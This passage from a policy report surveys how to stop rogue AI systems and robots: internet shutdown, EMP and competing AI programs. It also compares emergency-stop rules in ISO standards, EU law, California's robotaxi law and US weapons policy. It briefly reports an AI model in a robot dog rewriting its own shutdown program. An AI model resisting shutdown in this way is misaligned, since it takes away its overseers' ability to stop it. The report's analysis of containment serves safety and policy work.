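| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Action at more than 1,000 exchange points and on hundreds of cables | Satellites and private connections would remain |

Vermeer considers the directory the most manageable target. If it were disabled, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but this would mainly hinder people, who rely on it to translate names they can remember into the numbers computers use. Physical disconnection would be slower, but disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The networks would still be partly connected, and a rogue AI might need only a little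 of the remaining capacity.

Vermeer expects an internet shutdown to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, because industrial controls, banks, emergency services, traffic systems and armed forces all depend on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organize this without the internet.

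He is just as doubtful about the other two options. One is to damage electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The other is to release specialized AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it. These programs do not exist yet, and people could lose control of them too.

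Vermeer's conclusions depend partly on how capable he assumes the AI is. A less capable AI might be helpless without the address directory, but it would probably also be easier to stop locally. He leaves out local measures such as separating networks or cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are likely to be essential. He writes that if the authorities know where an AI is running, cutting power to that data center or region would probably be better than using nuclear weapons.

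A general internet shutdown would also cut many robots off from their operators. Warehouse trucks with a fleet server in the same building could keep working over the local Wi-Fi. Delivery robots and robotaxis that depend on distant servers would switch to their lost-link behaviour at about the same time.

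## What laws and safety standards require of an off-switch

Laws and technical standards limit how makers and operators can design an off-switch. The rules for factory machines, AI systems, driverless cars and weapons differ on who must be able to stop the machine, how fast it must stop, what happens if communication fails, whether anyone must confirm the stop, who tests it, and whether the rule covers a whole fleet.

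### Standards for industrial machines

Technical standards are voluntary, but if a maker follows an officially listed standard, EU authorities presume that its machine meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, sorts machinery standards into layers, with ISO 12100 covering safe design in general, ISO 13850 covering emergency stops, and ISO 3691-4 covering driverless industrial trucks.

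Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function. ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 accept only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and both end with the motor power off. A pause from a fleet server leaves the power on, so it doesn't count as an emergency stop. Neither standard sets a stopping time, because a metal press and a pallet truck need different times. The maker must assess the risks and decide how quickly the machine must stop.

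An emergency stop button normally covers the whole machine. ISO 13850 lets designers divide linked machines into sections with separate buttons if stopping everything would create new hazards or interrupt production unnecessarily. The "dead zone" that Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen proposed for warehouse fleets applies the same idea to moving robots.

For wireless controls, IEC 60204-1 requires a watchdog that stops the machine if no valid signal arrives within a specified time. Its 2005 edition exempted a machine carrying out a programmed task beyond radio range if no hazard could arise there. A truck finishing its released route through an empty aisle might have qualified. IEC 62745 adds detailed requirements for the radio link between a control unit and the machine.

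A wireless emergency stop button can't be the only one, because its battery may be flat or someone may have carried it away. Makers also have to prevent people from confusing a live button with a dead one, for example by lighting up the live one.

ISO 10218:2025, which covers industrial robot arms, requires the maker to provide stopping times and distances. The company building the work cell needs these to position fences and light curtains. If the arm keeps its motor power after a protective stop, a safety function has to check that it stays still. This confirms the stop only within the robot's own control system.

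### Balancing robots still lack a standard

According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't fully cover robots that balance actively. ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

The planned standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, a stage at which the text can still change a great deal. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot component supplier that belongs to the working group. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028.

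*prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, shows that Europe plans to adopt the standard too. The standard will apply to industrial sites, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid dancing in a restaurant. It also excludes robots that handle molten metal or work in explosive atmospheres.

The drafters have to decide what counts as a safe stop for a machine that falls over without power.

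### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It is binding law and covers most industrial robots sold in the EU. It excludes road vehicles, aircraft, weapons, and research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. At a trade fair, a maker may display a robot that doesn't comply if a visible sign makes this clear, but people must have adequate protection during demonstrations.

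An emergency stop has to end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". A stop that takes a second longer could therefore be justified for a humanoid robot that might fall if it halted mid-step. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if having one wouldn't reduce the risk.

After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. If it must keep the power on for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the stop. These rules and the emergency-stop rule don't apply to a mobile machine's travel, which has separate braking requirements. A humanoid's legs both move it around and hold it up while it works, so it is unclear which rules apply to them.

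Neither losing nor regaining a network connection may create a hazard, so a robot must not start moving unexpectedly when the Wi-Fi returns. Remote-controlled machines must also stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a specified time. The trash barrel in New York would have failed this requirement before its team added a watchdog.

The regulation has separate rules for autonomous machines that a supervisor oversees from a distance. The supervisor must have an accurate view of what the machine is doing, and may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The system may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices work. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the camera fails, just when a supervisor might most want one. The regulation partly makes up for this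 by barring the machine from operating while the supervisory function is inactive, but it doesn't specify whether a brief loss of video counts as inactive.

Control systems must also withstand foreseeable attacks, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it receives a stop command. A commercial robot that could rewrite its own shutdown program, as the AI model in Palisade's robot dog did, would probably break this rule. The machine must also be able to identify its safety software at any time and keep evidence of changes to it. This is less demanding than attestation because the regulation doesn't require a cryptographic signature.

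Makers must supply the procedures and any special equipment that users need to test the safety functions. Many makers are allowed to assess their own machines, but an outside body must take part if a self-learning system performs a safety function.

If machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. This rule clearly covers a robot arm and the conveyor that feeds it. It is doubtful that it covers 4,000 trucks in one warehouse, partly because it also excludes travel.

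### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention lost connections or fleets. Article 15 adds that systems should be resilient to faults, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans.

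Halting an AI system in a data center doesn't necessarily halt the robots it directs, so each robot would still need its own watchdog.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed fields such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws. An AI program that only plans a pallet truck's routes may fall into neither group.

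### California's two-minute rule

California has the most specific deadlines, but they apply to people and companies, not to the vehicles' braking. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, published by FindLaw, covers vehicles that run without a human operator inside, including robotaxis carrying passengers. The section took effect on 1 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives the same date for the matching regulations.

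A remote human operator must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one crew that called Waymo waited 53 minutes. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The last option may be difficult for Waymo, whose remote agents mostly give advice that the car's software can reject. Cars must also have a two-way voice link, and police and firefighters must have access to any manual override in the car.

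An emergency official can send the company a message identifying an area its cars should leave or avoid. Within two minutes, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid that area. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. In an area one kilometre across, a car at the centre driving at 15 kilometres per hour would need another two minutes on a clear road. In a traffic jam it might not get out, although the company would have met its deadline.

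An earlier draft of the regulations was stricter, prohibiting driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that had sent the message allowed them back (California DMV, 2026, marked-up text). Commenters objected that this went beyond the law, and the department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. But the department's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still describes the stricter version, in which any car already inside "must exit". The release warns that violations could lead to a company's permit being restricted or suspended.

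Companies certify their own compliance, and the state won't renew their permits without this certification. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires applicants for a deployment permit to submit a safety case and a report of the previous year's vehicle immobilizations. The section doesn't require a company to rehearse clearing an area with its whole fleet, or to confirm to the official that its cars have left. Mayor Lurie could therefore face the same uncertainty in another blackout, unless the company chose to tell him more.

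Some of these requirements could face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, suggests the required voice link may encroach on vehicle design, which federal regulators control. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice-link and override requirements but not from the hotline and the two-minute rule. Robotaxi companies must also follow the state Public Utilities Commission's separate rules, which the new regulations leave unchanged, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.

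### Weapons that behave unexpectedly

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is internal policy for weapons that can select or attack targets with some autonomy. Its principles require the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behavior. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the controls must give them transparent feedback on the system's status.

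The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commanders intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. If an enemy has jammed the radio, the weapon can't get that input, so it would have to end the attack by itself. Weapons in the "operator-supervised" class must also let an operator intervene before they cause unacceptable damage. The directive doesn't set a time in seconds for either requirement.

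The department first issued the directive in 2012, amended it in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 text was still the version on the department's website in May 2025. The 2012 version expressly barred certain weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version has no such sentence, but it requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines to include degraded communications and jamming.

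Testing requirements are stricter for autonomous weapons than for most civilian robots. The weapons must go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, and testers must check that critical safety features still work after software changes. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases.

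The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human to approve each attack, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association criticizes the new version for still not defining that phrase. The policy doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, such as the Shadow that flew to Colorado.

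### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who can stop it | How fast | Lost communication | Confirmation | Who tests | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850, IEC 60204-1 and IEC 62745 | Anyone who reaches a button | Depends on the risk | Wireless machines stop after a set time | No general duty | The maker | A button may cover linked machines |
| ISO 10218:2025 | People at the robot's controls | Maker provides stopping times | Depends on the control | Robot monitors its standstill if power stays on | Maker and cell builder | Only within a work cell |
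| EU Machinery Regulation | People at the machine; a remote supervisor | As quickly as is safe | Must not cause a hazard | Supervisor needs an accurate view | Maker, sometimes with an outside body | Only machines designed to work together |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | No time given | Not mentioned | No explicit duty | Maker, sometimes with an outside body | Not mentioned |
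| California, section 38751 | Remote operator; emergency crews using an override | 30 seconds to answer, 2 minutes to direct the fleet | Not mentioned | Not required | Company certifies itself | Yes, by area |
| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators | No fixed time | Counts as a failure to plan for | Feedback on system status | Military testers | Not specifically |

ISO 25785-1 is missing from the table because its requirements are not final.

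### Whether the law should require remote stops

Only some of these rules require a stop that works from a distance. The case for requiring one is strongest for machines in public places, where nobody nearby may know how to stop them. Staff at the Cupertino restaurant needed about a minute to stop a dancing humanoid even though they were holding it. A delivery robot on a sidewalk has no staff beside it, and a passer-by may not be able to reach its stop button safely.

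A legal duty would also help when a company is slow to act. Waymo kept its service running for almost an hour after requests from its cars surged during the blackout. Its incentives may differ from the city's, because the company loses fares when it stops, while blocked streets mostly delay other people.

Opponents can point out that a remote stop gives attackers a new target, and Nvidia makes a similar objection to off-switches in chips. If one key can stop every robot of a certain model, anyone who steals it can stop them all. Makers do make this kind of mistake, as with the flaw in Shark's cloud service that let one vacuum's certificate command others. Designers can limit the damage by building a channel that can stop a robot but not start or steer it. An attacker could then still block streets or halt a factory but couldn't drive a truck into someone.

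Governments could abuse a remote stop too. An official might clear driverless taxis from the area around a protest to make it harder for people to get there, or a manufacturer's home government might order the company to disable machines abroad. California's law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action, and it requires every message to state how long it will last. But the law lets a broad group of officials, including dispatchers and police officers, send messages, and it sets no limit on how often they can extend them. Public records of each order and a quick way to appeal would make abuse easier to detect and correct.

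A mass stop triggered by mistake could do serious harm. Hundreds of robotaxis stopping where they are could trap ambulances, and a remote power cut would make humanoids fall and drones crash. A law requiring every robot to have a remote power-off would therefore be a bad one. It would be much better to require a remote command that puts each machine into whatever state is safe for it.

Suppose that in an average year, a genuine emergency calls for a fleet-wide stop with probability p, and the stop prevents harm H. False or malicious stops occur with probability q and cause harm M. The switch is worth having if

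pH > qM.

If a city expects to need its off-switch once every ten years and to have a false stop once every five, the switch does more good than harm only if each genuine stop prevents more than twice the harm that a false one causes. Dividing the city into 20 areas with separate stop orders would reduce the harm from a typical mistake to about a twentieth, but it would help less against an attacker who could send all 20 orders.

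California's arrangement avoids some of these dangers because officials don't control the cars themselves. They send a message to the company, which directs its own fleet, so staff have a chance to spot a fake message. The law allows any commonly available means of communication and doesn't specify how to verify the sender. A company could call back to check, but a one-minute call would use up half of its two minutes.
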